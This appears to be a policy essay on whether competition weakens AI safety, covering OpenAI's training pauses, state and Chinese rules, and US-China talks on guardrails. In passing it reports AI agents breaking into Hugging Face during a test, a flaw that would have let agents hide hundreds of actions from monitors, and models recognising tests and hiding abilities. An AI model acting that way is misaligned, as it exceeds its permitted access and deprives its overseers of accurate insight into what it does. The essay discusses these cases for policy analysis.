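OpenAI twice stopped work on its best models though no law or agreement required it to, which disproves the strongest version of the race argument, that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. A weaker version, that competition makes companies take precautions too late, still fits the evidence quite well. By November, OpenAI considered cutting its training clusters off from the internet the responsible way to train frontier models. It had not done this before July, although doing so required no new invention.

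OpenAI may have delayed simply because it did not expect its agents to attack another company, a mistake it could have made even without rivals. The accidents also gave it more reason for restraint. After July, another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and action by regulators, so a pause protected OpenAI as well as the public. Formal models predict more caution under such conditions.

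Companies have sometimes taken precautions before anything went wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the safeguards let the companies release the models on schedule, so they gave up little by being cautious.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to reconcile with the race argument, because the company gave up a planned release in response to test results. But it did so only after a summer of accidents, and while it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. A company loses much less by holding back an improved version than by holding back its only competitive product. A long delay by a developer that had fallen behind and had no recent accident would be stronger evidence against the race argument.

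### Did competitors gain from the pauses?

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days. In July, Chinese developers trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the pauses delayed all of OpenAI's work by 25 days and Chinese developers lost no time, the gap would have shrunk by an eighth to a fifth. The real effect could be smaller, because some training continued, or larger, because many research projects remained suspended for longer. Either way, the pauses were too short to let a Chinese developer overtake OpenAI.

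OpenAI's American competitors were close enough to benefit from its pause in training, but Anthropic had suspended some of its own training at about the same time. Competitors probably gained more from the absence of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was still holding back in mid-November, than from OpenAI's few weeks without training. No company has published an estimate of the customers or research time it gained or lost, so the size of any gain is unknown.

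Anthropic argues against pausing alone because it fears that a developer that stops will lose its place at the frontier. OpenAI stopped for short periods and apparently kept its place, which suggests that a developer can pause for a few weeks without falling behind, but not that it could pause for a year.

### Calls to slow down together

Many people inside the companies want all developers to slow down together. In the petition "Pacing the Frontier", 1,386 people asked the US government to pace AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports a guess by one signatory, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, that they made up about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees of frontier laboratories. The signatories are not a random sample, so the petition shows that this view is common among staff but not that most of them share it.

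Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies thus committed unilaterally to the step that would slow them down little and left the slowdown itself to a joint decision. This is consistent with Anthropic's February policy, but a company that wanted credit for caution without falling behind its rivals would also propose it.

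### Secrecy and outside checks

Competition can also weaken safety work by making companies secretive. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. They dispute this. Korbak says his managers objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

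Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that OpenAI would have a strong incentive to deny retaliation if it had happened. But the company may also have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing private matters. Either way, its remaining staff may now hesitate to discuss a problem with an outside evaluator.

The researchers had been worried about a technical change that makes capability and safety conflict. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, and monitors check it for signs of deception. OpenAI recently let its models think for longer before writing each token. This seems to make them more capable, but they may write down less of their reasoning, leaving monitors less to check. A developer that refused the change could fall behind one that made it. OpenAI's research leaders agree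 with the three researchers that keeping models easy to monitor "requires an industry-wide commitment". Anthropic makes much the same argument about pausing.

Outside evaluators have gained some access since then. In October METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, reported that their pilot review at OpenAI had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards in regular use, but they had not verified this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced further work with METR and three other organisations.

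Anthropic has given METR "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But Anthropic does not let its employees share its model designs, because it considers them too likely to leak. This precaution is reasonable, since a leaked design could help a careless competitor, though it may also prevent METR from examining the kind of design change that worried the OpenAI researchers.

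## Has rivalry weakened governments' safety rules, and can rivals agree on limits?

Anthropic says it cannot commit to some precautions alone, and OpenAI's research leaders say much the same about keeping models easy to monitor. Governments could solve this problem by requiring every developer to take the precautions. But since January 2025, the US federal government has dropped most of the few duties it had placed on frontier developers, while several US states and China have added new ones. The US and China agreed in 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and its dangers, but nothing they have announced would slow AI development in either country.

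### What Washington repealed and what the states added

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, several times what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, to tell the government how it trained the model, how it protected it from theft and what its safety tests found. The order did not require a model to pass any test, and officials could not have used the reporting duty to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later. The government therefore lost information it needs to tell when stricter rules are necessary, but it did not lose any power to restrain developers.

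The administration kept the government's testing body but changed its purpose. The AI Safety Institute was always small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, and it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only with the companies' agreement. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit them. Its new tasks include assessing foreign adversaries' models and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. Its comparison of DeepSeek's safeguards with those of American models was useful safety research but also contributed to the rivalry.

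The China argument was less persuasive in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. The Senate removed the ban from its version of the bill by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost. Still, fear of China was not enough to get the ban through, even though Trump's party controlled both chambers. In December 2025 Trump tried again by signing an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress or a court overturns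 them.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

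These laws require companies to follow safety frameworks that the companies largely write themselves. Under California's law, a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

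The federal government's main new safety measure in 2026 was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Gan's model suggests that even a generous version would reduce the danger much less than a common limit on speed. Still, the accord marked a change of tone from two weeks earlier, when Trump had said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, according to a New York Times report cited by Rendall and colleagues.

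Rivalry with China gave supporters of deregulation a popular argument and changed the testing body's work. But it did not stop California and New York, where many of the companies and their investors are based, from adding rules.

### China's reviews before release

China's national government has regulated generative AI more strictly than Washington since August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, which includes most chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions that it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those that it should answer. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 and regulated services that imitate human companionship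 since July 2026.

The reviews mainly serve political control. Many of the forbidden answers concern subversion, national unity or other subjects that the Communist Party wants to keep out of public discussion, and a model that would help a hacker can still pass. The rules also exempt research and models that a company uses only internally. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model, which a Chinese-style review would not have covered.

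Chinese officials have also softened rules to help industry. Their first draft, in April 2023, would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version instead asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it added the exemption for research. Competition with American companies probably played a part, since China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, but the original requirement was also unworkable because no language model can guarantee accuracy.

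Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones while subject to these reviews, which counts against the warning from some American politicians that any rule would hand the race to China. The reviews may have delayed some Chinese products, but they evidently did not prevent a developer such as DeepSeek from coming close to the frontier.

### Would fewer rules buy a lasting lead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win in AI the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts its aim of national security but argues that deregulation does not achieve it. The belief depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that the lead makes a country safer.

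Abiri argues against the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Because software spreads quickly, Abiri argues, a country that deregulated would give up lasting protection for an advantage that lasts only months. The figures show that leads shrink, but they cannot show what deregulation would have done, because they come from 2024 and early 2025, when American rules barely changed. Someone who favours racing could also conclude from them that a country with a shrinking lead has to develop AI faster to keep it.

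It therefore matters how much the rules slow developers down. If a law made American developers 5 per cent slower while Chinese developers kept their pace, the United States would lose about 18 days of its lead each year, and a five-month lead would last more than eight years. If the law made them 50 per cent slower, the same lead would be gone in ten months. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, as California requires, should slow developers by far less than 5 per cent. Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a long pause than against the rules American legislators have passed.

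Abiri goes further, arguing that well-designed rules often speed up innovation because companies know what to expect. He credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. But much of the research he relies on concerns environmental law, and one review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is stronger evidence that rules do little harm than that they help.

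His last objection is that deregulation creates dangers at home. In the near term he worries most about cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation, then about biological weapons, and in the long run about AGI that nobody controls. If a government stops requiring checks on orders for synthetic DNA, a small group can more easily build a weapon with a model's help. This is a good argument for rules that protect the point of attack, such as the DNA supplier, because they work whichever model the attacker uses. It is a less convincing argument for rules that cover only American models, because an attacker could use a Chinese open-weight model instead.

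Governments also must decide before they know how large these dangers are. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". A country may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave its people exposed if it waits for proof. Rivalry pushes governments towards waiting, because a rule has immediate drawbacks and politicians can describe it as a gift to the other side, while the accidents it prevents are hard to see.

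### A lead as time for safety

A more serious case for racing is based on the danger of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, the builder will need time to test it and make it controllable. Only a developer with a comfortable lead would have that time. In his view, the United States could slow down at the most dangerous moment if it led by two years, but would have to press on or let China go first if it led by two months. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, a team that is far enough ahead takes no risks.

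A lead might also make a rival more willing to negotiate. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were winning, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to write its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

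The talks give his theory only partial support. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them when the two presidents met at the White House in September. A country that is behind has good reason to want the leader to slow down, so a lead may persuade the follower to negotiate, but it also makes the leader less willing to make concessions.

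Rendall and colleagues reject a race to AGI on three grounds. The first is that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. The argument for seeking a lead for the sake of safety depends on the more careful country getting that lead, which starting a race does not guarantee.

Their second reason is that a rival may act rather than accept losing. A race would encourage armies to automate, possibly including decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and a similar system might appeal to a weaker state that is falling behind. Some analysts worry that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defence so much that the enemy's weapons no longer deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts even if superintelligence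 directed them. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of losing its deterrent could make a state quick to strike in a crisis.

The third danger, which they consider new, is that the winner could lose control of its own AI, making it worthless to have been first. They want the United States to improve safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking China, which does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

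This reply is strongest against the argument for speeding up to win a bigger lead. It is a less complete answer to someone who only wants to keep the present lead, because the United States is already ahead and has to decide what to do with that advantage. In April 2026 Bessent put the lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. That would allow time for a good deal of testing but not for a long research programme.

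A lead also improves safety only if the country that holds it uses it to slow down, and a government that treats every delay as a victory for China will never do that. One American company could not slow down alone, because its American rivals would overtake it, so Washington would have to make them all slow down together. The best argument for racing therefore depends on binding federal rules, which the politicians who talk most about the race usually oppose. Their argument would be much more persuasive if they said in advance how large a lead would be enough and what they would require of American companies once the country had it.

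### From an incident channel to "joint guardrails"

Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Those controls are the only measure between the two countries that clearly limits how fast one of them can develop AI, and the United States imposed them without China's agreement.

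After Xi's visit to the White House later that week, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither has said what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026, which quotes both texts).

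The channel could be valuable even though it sets no limits. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. Neither country has to slow down to gain this protection, which is probably why they could agree on it first.

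The White House was careful to promise no more than a dialogue and an incident channel. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Sharing test methods would go further than exchanging views, because a Chinese laboratory could use an American test to find a dangerous ability it had missed. But the most useful tests may be the hardest to share, because a test of whether a model can design a weapon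 also reveals something about how to build one.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting computing power abroad. Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also mentioned a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

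The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("an algorithm must not decide on life and death"), on volny.centrum.cz, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of human control over AI in general but mentioned no limits on military systems. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Extending this to all major military operations would be a large step, if China describes the understanding the same way.

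Trump's statements that week are hard to reconcile. At the summit in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. On 20 November he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He may see no contradiction, since he could accept a deal between two leaders while rejecting an international regulator. At the same press conference he promised to keep pushing for new data centres.

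| Announcement | What it commits the two sides to | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Any duty to act on them |
| Incident channel, September | Setting up a way to contact each other | A definition of an incident |
| Testing practices, 10 November | Nothing yet: Bessent "expects" an exchange | A Chinese commitment, and a list of what they would share |
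| Military decisions, 20 November | Human involvement, according to Bessent | A written text and a definition of involvement |
| "Joint guardrails", 20 November | Adopting some, according to Trump | Content and dates |

None of these would limit the size of a training run, the number of data centres or the pace of research in either country.

The G20 is unlikely to go further. Its technology ministers met in North Carolina at the start of September and adopted a joint statement on AI, research, intellectual property, worker training and supply chains, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026). Before the meeting, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). G20 leaders will meet in Miami later in December, with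 an agenda centred on deregulation, energy and technological innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 there, and that meeting seems likelier than the summit itself to produce a decision on guardrails.

### Why a limit would be hard to check

If Trump and Xi wanted to limit speed, each would need to know whether the other was keeping the agreement. Satellite photographs helped the Americans correct their exaggerated estimate of Soviet missiles in 1961. But photographs cannot show how capable an AI model is, and Rendall and colleagues warn that existing measurements of capability are imprecise and often wrong.

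Data centres are the easiest part to see. If a chip and its cooling use 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, 100,000 chips draw about 137 megawatts, as much as a sizeable town. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size, but not what its chips are computing. The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. An agreement that limited only the number of chips would therefore also restrict ordinary business, which both governments want to expand.

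Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed a way for inspectors to check how chips had been used to train AI models. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check that the snapshots matched the records.

Inspecting a random sample of chips can be effective. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip used in the run is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. But if the country never declared those 10,000 chips, the sample can't include them. The method therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards, and years of smuggling and unofficial sales have made it difficult to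 know how many advanced chips China has. Companies would also have to let foreign inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

A limit on the size of training runs would become looser as methods improved. If researchers needed a third as much computing each year to get the same result, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each reduction while disagreeing about how fast methods were improving.

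Rivals could instead limit what models can do, which is closer to the danger. Each side would then have to test the other's best models, including unreleased ones. Those tests could miss dangerous abilities, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and a developer could train a model to hide an ability. Gan's common rule, which limits the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, would be even harder to check, because inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use on the same machines.

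The reported understanding on military decisions would be hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor it. Human involvement could mean a general approving a whole operation or an officer confirming each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to decide faster than an enemy, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with five seconds to accept a target is involved in the decision but adds little to it. Outside observers would find it almost impossible to tell this from careful judgment, because the weapon and its effects would look the same.

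Verification has to expose cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage, but it does not have to be perfect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint likewise depends on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing. If a secret training run takes four months and inspectors usually find it within two, a government has little to gain from attempting one. But if automated research shortened the run to three weeks, the same inspectors would arrive too late. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, but each government would first have to trust the monitoring system.
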